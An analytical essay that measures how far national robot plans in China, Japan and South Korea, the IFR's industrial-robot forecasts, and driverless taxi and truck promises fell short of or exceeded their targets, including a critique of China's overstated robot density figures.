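This makes a large difference to the score. China produced 212,000 industrial robots in 2020, according to the government's next robot industry plan, *“十四五”机器人产业发展规划*, which covers 2021 to 2025. If the target of 100,000 was a tripling, production started at about 33,000. The planned increase would then be 67,000 and the actual increase 179,000, which gives a realisation ratio of 267% for robots of any brand.

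For own-brand robots, Zhejiang Online (2016) gives sales of 22,257 in 2015. In 2020 Chinese suppliers shipped 45,347 robots to customers at home, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That makes the ratio:

(45,347 − 22,257) / (100,000 − 22,257) = 30%

This comparison is imperfect because production, unlike installations in China, includes exports and robots in storage. But Chinese makers sold mainly to Chinese customers, and exports could hardly have made up the shortfall of 55,000. China almost certainly also missed its goal of 50,000 own-brand robots with six or more axes, since Chinese companies sold fewer than 50,000 robots of all kinds at home.

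The gap between 212,000 and 45,347 is probably too wide to come only from foreign companies' factories in China. China's official production figure was larger than the roughly 168,000 robots that all suppliers installed in the country that year, even though China was also importing robots. The official category is probably broader than the IFR's.

Starting levels need checking as well. Zhejiang Online says the 22,257 robots were 313.3% more than the year before, which would mean that Chinese companies sold about 5,400 in 2014. DGI, using IFR data, says Chinese companies made 28% of the more than 57,000 robots installed in China that year, or about 16,000. The decimal point in 313.3% is probably misplaced, which would put the true growth at about a third.

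Chinese suppliers reached 100,000 robots a year two or three years late. Judging by their market share, they installed about 130,000 in China in 2023 and had probably passed 100,000 the year before. In 2025 they installed 195,000. The planners missed their date by less than GM or Foxconn did, and the 30% score doesn't reflect how quickly suppliers made up the shortfall.

### Chinese robot makers' share of their own market

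The robot plan was part of Made in China 2025, a ten-year programme to upgrade the country's industry. The programme also aimed to raise Chinese robot makers' market share. A technology roadmap that government advisers wrote to accompany it set targets of 50% of the home market by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

Chinese companies supplied 28% of the robots installed in China in 2014, about 31% in 2016 (the IFR counted about 27,000 out of 87,000) and 27% in 2020. Annual installations nearly tripled between 2014 and 2020, and the number supplied by Chinese companies grew at about the same rate.

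Chinese suppliers' share then jumped to 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). It slipped to 55% in 2025. Chinese suppliers' installations grew by 15% that year, while foreign suppliers' grew by 27%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The rise from 28% to 55% was 64% of the increase needed to reach the roadmap's 70%.

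Chinese suppliers' share of the robot market varies widely by industry. China Daily reported in 2017 that foreign companies held 85% of the market in the car industry and 60% in electronics. By 2024 Chinese suppliers had 59% of the market in electronics and 90% in metal and machinery, but only 31% in the car industry. They also supplied all 5,700 robots that China's textile, leather and clothing factories installed.

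Reliability matters most in car plants, for the reasons GM discovered at Hamtramck, and it was the Chinese makers' known weakness. DGI reports that in June 2016 a leading Chinese official described the industry as "plagued by low quality, overinvestment and too much duplication". Five years later, after a great deal of public spending, the 2021–2025 plan still listed weak foundations and a shortage of high-end products among the problems to solve. It called for research on precision gears, motors and controllers, which Chinese makers had long imported.

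### How China's robot density fell by two-thirds

Robot density looked like the clearest success of the 2016 plan, which set a target of 150 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees by 2020. The IFR put China at 246 in 2020, ninth in the world. In 2016 the IFR had given the starting level as 36, but a year later China Daily quoted 49 for what seems to be the same year. The actual increase was 184% of the planned increase using the lower figure and 195% using the higher one. The government cited the 246 figure in its next plan and noted that it was nearly twice the world average.

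The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put China's robot density at 402 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2022 and 470 in 2023, ahead of Germany and Japan. Newspapers, think tanks and politicians cited the 2023 figure as proof that China was automating faster than the West, even after allowing for its size.

Anybody could have worked out that something was odd. China had about 1.76 million industrial robots in 2023. Dividing by 470 and multiplying by 10,000 gives the number of employees that the IFR was using:

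1,760,000 / 470 × 10,000 = about 37 million

The IFR's president, Takayuki Ito, spoke publicly of "a huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people" in a release carried by Business Wire. That is less than a third of the people who work in Chinese manufacturing.

ameliakmichael, in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, a post on the newsletter site Substack, traced the number to its likely source. China's statistical yearbook has a line for manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", which was 35.8 million in 2023. It leaves out private companies and rural ones, a habit left over from the planned economy, when private companies barely existed. The IFR seems to have used this line or something close to it. A robot in a private factory therefore counted toward China's density, but the people working beside it didn't.

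China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. Using the 105 million, ameliakmichael calculated a density of 167 robots per 10,000 employees for 2023.

In April 2026 the International Federation of Robotics switched to updated official labour data, which put China's figure for 2024 at 166 and moved the country from third place in the world to 22nd. ameliakmichael added a note to the post saying that the new figure was very similar to the earlier estimate.

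It is, but the match is partly luck. The two figures are for different years, and the IFR said that 166 was a 17% increase on the year before, which makes its new figure for 2023 about 142. The IFR must therefore be dividing by a larger workforce than ameliakmichael did:

2,027,000 / 166 × 10,000 = about 122 million

That is almost exactly the census's 105 million employees plus its 18 million self-employed. The IFR had previously left out most of the workers, and if it did add these two groups, it now includes some whom the term "employees" doesn't obviously cover. Counting employees alone would give about 190 for 2024. The difference is small next to the original error, but the new figure still depends on which workers the IFR counts.

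China's newest robot density figure is 193 per 10,000 workers for 2025, which ranks it 19th, according to *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, an article in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas on the IFR's November 2026 release. The article reports a 147% rise since 2020, which implies a density of 78 that year. Dividing China's stock of about 943,000 robots in 2020 by its 121 million workers also gives 78 per 10,000.

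China comfortably beat its 2020 target of 150 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers on the old count, but on the new count it was barely halfway there. It reached 150 during 2024, four years late, and still isn't in the top ten countries for robot density.

### Which density should count?

China's planners set the density target in 2016 using the figures that everyone used then, so it seems unfair to judge them by a workforce figure that the IFR adopted ten years later. On that argument, China met its target.

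But the old basis also made progress look faster than it was. China had about 256,000 robots in 2015, and a density of 49 implies a workforce of 52 million. By 2020 the implied workforce was 38 million, though China hadn't lost a quarter of its factory workers. Many had probably moved to private companies, or their employers had changed legal form, so the yearbook figure no longer included them. Each worker dropped from the figure raised the density without anyone installing a robot.

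Holding the workforce at its 2015 level of 52 million removes this effect and still respects what the planners had in mind. A density of 150 would then have taken about 785,000 robots, and China had 943,000. The stock grew by 687,000 robots against the 529,000 needed, a realisation ratio of 130%, which seems the fairest score for the target. The official density overstates the result by implying that China installed nearly twice as many robots as its planners had called for.

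Someone who wants to know how automated a typical Chinese factory was in 2020 should ignore all of this and use 78.

| Target | Basis | Start | Result | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 robots a year by 2020 | All brands, production | about 33,000 | 212,000 | 267% |
| 100,000 robots a year by 2020 | Chinese brands, home sales | 22,257 | 45,347 | 30% |
| Density of 150 by 2020 | Old workforce figure | 49 | 246 | 195% |
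| Density of 150 by 2020 | New workforce figure | about 20 | 78 | about 45% |
| Double the 2020 density by 2025 | Old workforce figure | 246 | about 630 | about 156% |
| Double the 2020 density by 2025 | New workforce figure | 78 | 193 | 147% |

### Doubling by 2025

The 2021–2025 plan set a target of doubling robot density. The target can still be checked after the revision because it is a ratio. If the IFR undercounts workers by the same proportion in the start and end years, the error cancels out. China exceeded the target a year early on both the old and revised bases. The old-basis result in the table is an estimate, because the IFR has dropped that series. It assumes that the workforce stayed at 37 million while the stock grew to about 2.34 million robots.

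The target was easy, which makes a result of around 150% less impressive as planning. Density on the old basis had risen fivefold in the previous five years, so a doubling meant a sharp slowdown. If Chinese factories had kept installing 168,000 robots a year, as they did in 2020, they would have added 840,000 by the end of 2025. About 100,000 old ones would have dropped out of the stock under the IFR's 12-year rule. The total would have risen from 943,000 to about 1.68 million, which is 78% of the increase needed to double it.

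The government also announced the target late. It published the plan in December 2021, when the first of the five years was almost over and China's stock of robots had passed one million. In January 2023 the industry ministry and 16 other departments issued an action plan with the same target, reported in Xinhua's *China to boost density of manufacturing robots* (2023). By the end of 2022 density had already reached 402 on the old basis, so 63% of the promised increase came before the action plan, which was a forecast of only the last three years.

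The plan's other goals are harder to score. Robot companies' revenue was to grow by more than 20% a year, which is a clear target, but revenue depends on prices as well as the number of robots sold. China was also to build three to five industrial clusters with international influence and achieve breakthroughs in a batch of core technologies, goals vague enough that the government could claim to have met them.

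### How much of this did the plans cause?

Jane Heffner, the IFR's president in 2026, said that China's success was based on the national robotics strategy that began ten years earlier. The federation represents companies that benefit from such strategies. According to DGI, Chinese demand for industrial robots was already growing by about 40% a year from 2010 to 2014, before planners set the strategy's targets. Annual installations grew by about 20% a year from 2014 to 2020, but growth normally slows as a market gets bigger, so this doesn't show that the plan failed. DGI attributes the demand to factories that wanted to cut labour costs, raise productivity and control quality. Earlier state plans may have helped too.

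To make robots cheaper to develop and buy, the 2021–2025 plan relied on tax deductions for research, insurance for buyers of newly developed equipment, government purchasing, and encouragement to banks and investment funds. Measures like these can raise sales quickly if robots can already do the work. An electronics factory might buy fifteen robots instead of ten, and a robot company that would have gone bankrupt might survive, cut its prices and learn from its customers' complaints. China's suppliers gained little market share from foreign competitors for years and then took almost half the market in about three years, which is roughly what one would expect if subsidies had kept them in business long enough to become competitive.

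Subsidies also affect the statistics, because a robot that a factory bought only for the subsidy stays in the IFR's stock figures as long as any other. Nobody knows how many Chinese robots stand idle, but the official's complaint in 2016 about overinvestment suggests that some were idle then.

### Japan's trillion yen

Japan's government adopted its New Robot Strategy in February 2015. Japan already had one of the most automated manufacturing sectors in the world, and the strategy aimed to also spread robots to care homes, farms, construction sites and shops. Its main targets for 2020 were to double the market for manufacturing robots from 600 billion to 1.2 trillion yen and to expand the market for all other robots twentyfold, from 60 billion to 1.2 trillion yen.

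Market size is an awkward measure of automation. If robots halve in price and factories install 50% more of them, automation increases but the market shrinks. The manufacturing target is still fairly easy to check, because its baseline of 600 billion yen was roughly the value of Japanese companies' annual production of industrial robots. In 2020 that production was worth between 700 and 800 billion yen, a realisation ratio of 17% to 33%. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but even in 2018, a much better year, production was only about 900 billion yen, a realisation ratio of 50%.

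Japan's target of 1.2 trillion yen for robots outside manufacturing was never realistic. To meet it, Japan would have had to buy or build about $11 billion worth of service robots in 2020, roughly as much as the IFR's survey recorded in sales worldwide that year. The survey counts both professional and household robots but misses many producers.

The strategy also set targets for the share of assembly processes that used robots, 25% in large companies and 10% in small ones. Like Foxconn's promise to automate 30% of its work, these targets are hard to check because it is unclear what should be counted. Two inspectors could reach very different percentages for the same factory, depending on what they treated as a process.

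### Care robots

Care for old people attracted more attention abroad than any other part of the strategy. Japan has the oldest population of any large country and a chronic shortage of care workers, and its governments have been reluctant to fill the gap through immigration. Robots that lift people out of bed, help them walk or keep them company seemed like a solution well suited to Japan.

The strategy promised a domestic market for care robots worth 50 billion yen in 2020. It also promised that 80% of people would want to use robots when caring for somebody, up from about 60%, and that 80% would want robots to help care for them, up from about 65%. Lifting machines were to eliminate the situations that put care workers at high risk of back injury.

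It's odd for an industrial plan to include a target for people's willingness to use robots. Survey answers are weak evidence of deployment, because somebody can like the idea of a lifting robot without having to pay for one, store it or learn to use it. Sales are a better test, and private researchers put them at around 2 billion yen a year, a few percent of the plan's market target.

In a 2019 national survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, only about 10% had introduced any care robot, according to James Wright, an anthropologist who studied the use of robots in a Japanese care home. The government had spent over $300 million on developing care robots by then.

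Wright's book, *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), helps explain the low figure. Staff at the home tried a lifting machine called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and the humanoid Pepper. They stopped using Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time away from the residents, and it could lift only some of them comfortably. Pepper was supposed to lead exercise classes, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that the residents would join in. Paro was popular, but one resident became so attached to it that staff had to monitor her. Staff also had to move, charge, clean and explain the robots.

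In a hypothetical care home, 50 residents each need lifting six times a day, which makes 300 lifts. If fetching and fitting a machine adds two minutes to each lift, staff have ten more hours of work a day. The machine may still be worth buying as safety equipment, because back injuries drive people out of the job. But a government that expected it to relieve a staff shortage would have made the shortage slightly worse.

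Japanese prefectures subsidized care robots to different degrees, and the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used these differences to study the effects on nursing homes. The subsidies led more homes to adopt robots. Homes that adopted them employed somewhat more care workers than similar homes that didn't, and most of the extra staff were on flexible contracts. This is good for the workers and probably for the residents, but the national strategy was supposed to help homes manage with fewer people.

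A subsidy helps when a buyer is hesitating over the price. In the care homes Wright describes, the machine took longer than a person, and a lower price would not have changed that. A subsidy to a Chinese metalworking shop pays for a robot to repeat a weld on identical parts. Care home residents differ from one another, and any of them may be in pain, frightened or half asleep.

Adoption has grown since, mostly of devices that don't touch people. In a 2022 survey for Japan's health ministry, about 30% of residential care homes used monitoring equipment, such as sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, while only about 10% used lifting aids. Bed sensors save night staff from checking every room, and the government counts them as care robots, though few other people would. The ministry now uses the term "care technology" instead, and the government's newer target is for 90%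 of care providers to use digital tools or robots by 2029, up from 29% in 2023. Homes that buy record-keeping software will count toward this target, so Japan could easily meet it without using robots to lift people.

### South Korea's 700,000 robots

South Korea's government missed its robot target by more than half, even though the country has the highest robot density in the world. In March 2019 it announced that the country would have 700,000 manufacturing robots by 2023, up from about 320,000. That meant adding 380,000 in five years, or 76,000 a year, when South Korean factories had never installed much more than 40,000 in one year.

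South Korean factories installed fewer robots than the government had planned. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), installations have been about 31,000 a year since 2019. Five years at that rate makes 155,000 robots, or 41% of the promised increase. That percentage is generous because it treats the government's figure as a running total of robots supplied and doesn't subtract any that factories scrapped. The IFR's estimate of robots in use rose from about 300,000 in 2018 to about 380,000 in 2023, which is 20% of the promised increase.

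The government planned to help install roughly 7,500 robots, about 2% of the number it promised. These would serve as examples in industries that used few robots, such as textiles, food and metal casting. It relied on persuading private companies to follow the examples and install the rest.

South Korea's high robot density may have made the target of doubling its robot stock harder to reach. The density comes from the country's large car and electronics industries, which are the biggest robot users everywhere. Those factories bought their robots years ago and now mostly buy replacements, or new machines when they build a new line. To reach the target, the government needed small textile and food companies to adopt robots as heavily as Hyundai and Samsung. The IFR expects South Korean demand to pick up in 2027, but it attributes this to investment that carmakers have already planned.

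Robot density would have been a very unreliable measure of this plan's progress. The IFR's figure for South Korea rose by 21%, from 1,012 for 2023 to 1,220 for 2024, though new robots could have added at most about 8% to the stock. The figure then fell to 1,066.

At the end of 2023 the government set a new goal of one million robots by 2030. Press reports at the time broke this down into about 680,000 robots in manufacturing and 320,000 in services. The total is higher than the old goal, but the manufacturing part is lower and is due seven years later.

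Even the lower number looks out of reach at the present pace. South Korean factories installed about 40,000 robots a year from 2015 to 2018, and under the 12-year rule the IFR will start removing these from its stock at the end of 2027. If companies keep installing 31,000 a year, more robots will leave the count than enter it, and the stock in 2030 will be about the same as in 2023. The service robots could still arrive, since restaurants and hotels can lease wheeled tray carriers cheaply, and in that case the government may well reach its million with machines that do no factory work.

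### Were these ever meant as forecasts?

Officials in all three countries could reasonably object to having their plans scored as forecasts. Governments use national plans to tell ministries, local governments and banks what to promote. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics described the outline of China's latest five-year plan as a framework document that sets the overall direction, and Xinhua wrote that China would "strive" to double its robot density. On this view, a target works like a sales quota. The government sets it above the level it expects so that people try harder, and getting halfway to an ambitious number can be a success. The European Union could defend its target for AI use among firms in the same way.

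The South Korean government meant its figure of "700,000 robots by 2023" as encouragement, so its ministers shouldn't be called liars, but the figure should still be compared with actual deployment. People who read it in a newspaper have no way of knowing how it was meant, and some will make decisions based on it. Japan's case is the most serious. A country that believes robots will soon look after its old people has less reason to raise care workers' pay, train more of them or admit them from abroad, and these measures take time, so a late start is a problem.

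The defence also assumes that the target was ambitious, and China's doubling target wasn't. A target's ambition can only be judged against what would have happened if nothing changed. In South Korea, five more years at the 2018 pace of about 38,000 robots a year would have added 190,000. That estimate would have been 35,000 too high, while the plan was 225,000 too high. In China, constant annual additions would have produced a total of 1.68 million robots in 2025, and the government's target implied about 1.89 million. The actual total was about 2.34 million, so the target was closer but still 450,000 too low.

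## The robot industry's own forecasts

Each autumn the IFR forecasts how many industrial robots factories worldwide will install in the current year and, usually, up to three years ahead. Unlike a government with a robot target, the IFR does not buy or subsidize robots, so its figures are only predictions. They are easy to check because the IFR later counts the robots installed.

The robot industry's forecasts since 2018 have missed by about 10% on average, and they have been too high about twice as often as too low. GM's and Foxconn's automation plans missed by much more. But repeating the last published annual count would have missed by about 12%, which is only slightly worse than the industry's forecasts.

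### Installations and stock since 2018

| Year | Robots installed worldwide | Operational stock at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 423,000 | 2.44 million |
| 2019 | 387,000 | 2.74 million |
| 2020 | 390,000 | 3.03 million |
| 2021 | 526,000 | 3.48 million |
| 2022 | 553,000 | 3.90 million |
| 2023 | 541,000 | 4.28 million |
| 2024 | 542,000 | 4.66 million |
| 2025 | just over 600,000 | about 5 million |

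Installations jumped in 2021, stayed roughly flat for three years and rose again in 2025. The stock grew by about 9% or more every year, even when installations were flat, because factories installed far more robots than the IFR removed from its count under its 12-year rule.

That makes the stock easier to forecast than installations. In 2019 the IFR's *Strong performance in the US, Europe and Japan drives global industrial robot* forecast almost 4 million robots in operation by 2022, and the actual number was 3.9 million. About 2 million of those robots were already operating when the IFR made the forecast, so it could be wrong only about the other half.

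### Fourteen forecasts and their results

The table below covers the forecasts since 2018 whose dates have passed. An error of +20% means the forecast was 20% above the latest count. The last column gives the error of a "no change" forecast, which repeats the last full-year count available at the time.

| Made in | For | IFR forecast | Latest count | IFR error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
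| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | 526,000 | +20% | −28% |
| 2019 | 2019 | 421,000 | 387,000 | +9% | +9% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | +6% | −24% |
| 2021 | 2021 | 435,000 | 526,000 | −17% | −27% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 500,000 | 542,000 | −8% | −29% |
| 2022 | 2022 | 570,000 | 553,000 | +3% | −7% |
| 2022 | 2023 | 614,000 | 541,000 | +13% | −4% |
| 2022 | 2024 | 653,000 | 542,000 | +20% | −5% |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | about 601,000 | +15% | −14% |
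| 2023 | 2023 | 590,000 | 541,000 | +9% | +2% |
| 2023 | 2024 | 600,000 | 542,000 | +11% | +2% |
| 2024 | 2024 | 541,000 | 542,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 2024 | 2025 | 555,000 | about 601,000 | −8% | −10% |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | about 601,000 | −4% | −10% |

The 2018 forecast for 2021 exists in three versions. Bauer wrote in the *Foreword* to that year's edition that sales would pass 600,000. The IFR's *President's Report* gave about 625,000, and the trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION reported about 630,000. Using Bauer's figure would reduce the error to 14%.

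There is no row for 2020. The IFR's *Introduction* (2020) describes that year's fourth chapter, where forecasts normally appear, as a discussion of the pandemic's effects. In the IFR's *Record 2.7 Million Robots Work in Factories Around the Globe* (2020), Milton Guerry, its president at the time, said it might take until 2022 or 2023 to get back to the pre-crisis level. But factories installed slightly more robots in 2020 than in 2019 and passed the 2018 record in 2021.

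### Does the IFR beat "no change"?

The IFR's forecasts were slightly more accurate than a no-change forecast, with an average error of 10% compared with 12%. The IFR was closer in seven of the 14 cases and the no-change forecast was closer in five. In the other two, the IFR had itself predicted a flat year. The 14 forecasts cover only six different years, so one surprise can determine the result of several comparisons. The IFR was closer when the market grew, and the five forecasts that did worse than no change were all made in 2022 and 2023, just before and during the plateau.

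A forecast of no change is a weak benchmark in a growing market, so the IFR's forecasts can also be compared with a continuation of past growth. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (IFR, 2019) reported that installations had grown by 19% a year for five years. Four more years at that rate would have produced about 850,000 installations in 2022. The IFR forecast 584,000, and the result was 553,000. In 2022 the five-year growth rate was 11%, which would have produced about 785,000 installations in 2025 if it had continued. The IFR's forecast of 690,000 was again much closer to the actual figure. Both times the IFR correctly expected growth to slow, but it slowed more than forecast.

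Older forecasts help the IFR's case too. Robohub's *IFR predicts 15% industrial robot growth through 2018* (2015) reported a forecast of about 400,000 installations in 2018, up from about 221,000 in 2014. The forecast was 5% below the actual number. The IFR's forecast two years earlier was far too low. Robohub's *IFR reports show bright future for robotics industry* (2013) reported projected growth of 6% a year to 2016, which would have meant about 195,000 robots that year, but factories installed 304,000.

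An error of 20% looks mild next to the company plans, but part of the difference is arithmetic. The IFR forecasts all the robots that factories install in a year, while the realisation ratio counts only the increase. When the IFR made its 2022 forecast for 2024, the latest count was 517,000, so the ratio is:

(542,000 − 517,000) / (653,000 − 517,000) = 18%

On the same basis, the 2018 forecast for 2021 scores 58%, the 2019 forecast for 2022 scores 81%, and the 2022 forecast for 2025 scores 49%. These scores are better than Foxconn's 3%, but the 18% is no better than the score for South Korea's plan for 700,000 robots.

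Timing errors also look larger. The industry reached Bauer's 600,000 robots a year in 2025, four years late. It reached 500,000 by the end of 2021, although the IFR had expected that year that this would happen in 2024.

### How the IFR makes a forecast

Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, describes the forecasts in one sentence as a "consolidated assessment" of economic factors, technological progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, major users and national robotics associations. Müller gives no formula or weights, so outsiders cannot rerun an old forecast to find which input was wrong.

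The economic part is fairly conventional. In 2021, for example, the IFR started from projected world economic growth of 6% that year and 4.5% the next. The industry's part includes order books. Factories order robots months before installing them, so a robot maker's spring orders are a good indicator of its autumn deliveries.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) also runs a quarterly survey of orders, but the survey measures them by value, the IFR noted in 2024. Value can be a misleading guide to the number of robots sold. In 2018, for example, the number sold rose by 6% but their value rose by only 1%.

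### Why many buyers are easier to forecast than one

World installations are the sum of thousands of separate decisions, and many of the mistakes in forecasting them cancel out. Suppose 10,000 factories of equal size buy robots, and a forecaster is typically wrong by 100% about each of them. If the mistakes are unrelated, the typical error on the total is:

100% / √10,000 = 1%

While Foxconn was missing its target by 97%, other buyers raised world robot installations from 178,000 in 2013 to 254,000 in 2015. Their purchases could offset Foxconn's shortfall in a worldwide forecast, but not in a forecast for Foxconn alone.

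The IFR's real error is about ten times larger than 1% because factories don't decide independently. They face the same recessions, interest rates and shortages. Even a tiny correlation between the mistakes, 0.01 on a scale where 1 means that they move in lockstep, raises the typical error to:

100% × √(0.01 + 0.99/10,000) = about 10%

Adding more buyers barely reduces this error, because a pandemic or a trade war hits all of them.

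The IFR's forecast of the world total for 2024 was almost exactly right because its regional errors cancelled out. It expected installations in the Americas to rise by 6%, but they fell by 10%. Its figure for the Americas was 18% too high, while its figures for Asia and Europe were 3% to 4% too low.

Forecast errors for different countries are also less likely to cancel out when one country dominates. China accounted for 59% of installations in 2025. Müller had thought installations there could grow by around 10% a year, but they grew by 20%. The difference is about 29,000 robots, slightly more than the IFR's total forecast error for that year.

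### Forecasting a year that is nearly over

The IFR publishes its forecasts in September or October, when about three-quarters of the year has passed, so forecasts for the current year ought to be easy. Their average error is 7%, compared with 12% or 13% for later years. The no-change forecast has an average error of 9% for the current year.

Surprisingly, the IFR doesn't do much better than 7%, probably because it knows less about the current year than the publication date suggests. In its September 2025 outlook, it cited first-quarter orders and said that events in the second quarter had made reliable forecasting very difficult.

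The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) can take months to settle its count for a finished year. In June 2026, its *What's Next in Automation* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 621,000 for 2025, and by September the IFR had cut it to just over 600,000. If a count made nearly six months after the year ended can change by about 3%, a forecast made three months before the end can't be expected to be exact.

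### The boom of 2021 and the plateau that followed

The worst forecast for a current year came in October 2021, when the IFR (2021) predicted a 13% rebound for that year, driven by investments that firms had postponed during the pandemic. Industrial Automation India's *Robot Sales Rise Again* (2021) reported the first count for 2020 as 384,000 robots. The forecast was right about the direction and at least one of the reasons, but the rise was about 35% on the latest counts.

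Nearly three-quarters of the extra robots went to China, where installations rose from about 176,000 to 275,000. Carmakers and their suppliers increased their purchases even faster than electronics firms did. Demand for consumer electronics had soared during the pandemic, and shortages had persuaded manufacturers that they needed more capacity.

The IFR then made the opposite mistake. Its *World Robotics 2022* listed "full order books" among the reasons for optimism and also noted a scarcity of raw materials and components. When suppliers can't get parts, deliveries run late and orders pile up, and the backlog looks like future demand. The full order books of 2022 therefore partly reflected what customers had wanted in 2021. European installations reached a record in 2023 as firms finished delayed projects, then fell by 8% the next year.

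Müller (2023), in *World Robotics 2023 Industrial Robots*, acknowledged that the world economy was slowing but didn't expect robot installations to slow with it in 2023, and forecast growth of 7%. Installations fell by 2%. Electronics firms installed 31,000 fewer robots than in 2022, a drop of 20%. Without that drop, installations worldwide would have risen by about 20,000, half the increase the IFR had forecast.

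The forecasts tend to follow recent demand. The IFR predicted 690,000 robot installations for 2025 after the boom, 555,000 after two years of the plateau, and 575,000 when orders picked up. The actual number was closer to the last two forecasts but higher than both, whereas the forecasts made after the boom were too high.

### Optimism and revised counts

The IFR has an interest in high forecasts because its members include robot makers. Executives from these companies have led it, including Marina Bill of ABB and, by September 2025, Takayuki Ito of Fanuc. ABB sponsored the cover and editorial of the 2023 edition, and Fanuc sponsored those of the 2025 edition. The 2023 edition said that installations would "smash" the 700,000 mark in 2026.

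The 14 forecasts were 5% too high on average. Nine were too high, four were too low and one was almost exact. Salesmanship doesn't explain why the forecasts of 2013 and 2021 were so far below the results. Robot makers also have a reason to want accurate figures, since they use such forecasts to decide how many robots to build. Extrapolating from recent events explains the errors better than bias does, though both can push forecasts up after a good year.

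The forecast errors depend on which count is used, because the counts were later revised. The count for 2017 rose from 381,000 to 400,000, and the count for 2021 rose from 517,000 to 526,000. Using the first count for 2019, 373,000, would raise the error of that year's forecast from 9% to 13%. These changes are as large as the gap between the IFR's average error and that of the no-change forecast, so the IFR's small lead is weak evidence that its forecasts are better.

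### Forecasts still open

Four editions contain forecasts whose dates haven't passed:

- 2023: more than 700,000 installations in 2026.
- 2024: 575,000 in 2026 and 602,000 in 2027.
- 2025: more than 700,000 by 2028.
- 2026: 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

Factories almost reached the figure forecast for 2027 two years early. The three forecasts for 2026 differ by at least 125,000 robots, and the newest deserves the most weight. Applying the average error of current-year forecasts to it gives a range of about 610,000 to 705,000 robots.

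The forecast of 806,000 for 2029 is much less certain. Only four earlier forecasts in the table were made three years ahead, and they ranged from 20% too high to 8% too low. If the new one is off by no more than that, factories will install between about 670,000 and 875,000 robots in 2029, which would be a record even at the low end.

Early signs suggest that robot demand will rise in 2026. The IFR reported strong first-quarter sales in North America and Asia. Japan's robot association expects record orders of 1.22 trillion yen, according to M Report's *JARA Forecasts Industrial Robot Orders to Reach Record ¥1.22 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Its January forecast, based on figures up to October 2025, was out of date within months because demand linked to AI servers exceeded it.

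## Driverless taxis and trucks

The IFR could base its forecasts on decades of robot sales, but companies that promised driverless cars in the 2010s had no comparable data because nobody had yet sold driverless rides. Nearly all their early promises failed. From about 2023, however, driverless taxis spread quickly through a few American and Chinese cities, so people who had learned to ignore the promises were also wrong.

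### What the companies said

In August 2016 Ford said it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car carrying paying passengers in 2021. In November 2017 General Motors told investors that its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, would launch a taxi service "at scale" in dense cities in 2019. The same month, the British government said it wanted to see "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on UK roads by 2021".

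Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced its plans as vehicle orders. In March 2018 it made a deal with Jaguar for up to 20,000 electric cars in the first two years of production, which it said would be enough for about a million trips a day. Two months later it made a deal with Fiat Chrysler for up to 62,000 minivans, with no end date. Waymo had about 600 minivans at the time.

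Tesla made the largest promise. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that "next year for sure" Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road, except where regulators took longer to approve them. Most would be customers' cars that Tesla would convert with a software update.

In 2021 Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, told investors it would start hauling freight without drivers in late 2023. Baidu, the Chinese search company, said its Apollo Go taxis would be in 65 cities by 2025, up from five.

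Ford stated an intention, the British government expressed a wish, and Waymo held an option to buy vehicles. Only Musk said "for sure", and Tesla fell short of its target by the most vehicles.

### How the promises turned out

| Promise | Deadline | In place at the deadline | Realisation ratio | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM: driverless taxis at scale | 2019 | None | 0% | Never reached |
| Tesla: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None | 0% | Almost six years so far |
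| Ford: high-volume driverless car | 2021 | None | 0% | Never reached |
| Britain: driverless cars on the roads | 2021 | No regular service | 0% | Over four years |
| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars | About 2022 | Several hundred cars | Under 5% | Almost four years so far |
| Aurora: driverless freight | 2023 | None | 0% | 16 months |
| Baidu: 65 cities | 2025 | 22 cities | 28% | Almost a year so far |
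| Tesla: half the US population | 2025 | Austin, with staff on board | Under 2% | Almost a year so far |
| Pony.ai: 1,000 driverless taxis | 2025 | 1,159 | Over 100% | None |
| Waymo: five more US cities | 2026 | Ten more by October | 200% | None |

Cruise opened a paid driverless service in San Francisco in June 2022, two and a half years later than planned. The service started small, with about 30 cars that ran at night. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving system, in October 2022. Britain did not pass a law allowing driverless cars into general use until 2024, and it set spring 2026 as the earliest date for small taxi pilots.

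Waymo's two agreements allowed for up to 82,000 vehicles. In November 2026 it recalled what appears to be its whole fleet to correct the software, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number at 4,488. Eight years after the agreements, then, Waymo had added about 5% of the vehicles it had the right to buy:

(4,488 − 600) / 82,000 = 5%

Customers owned a million Teslas with the cameras and computer that Musk had in mind for driverless taxis, but none of those cars carried passengers without a driver in 2020. In 2024 Musk presented the Cybercab, a two-seater built for driverless taxi service.

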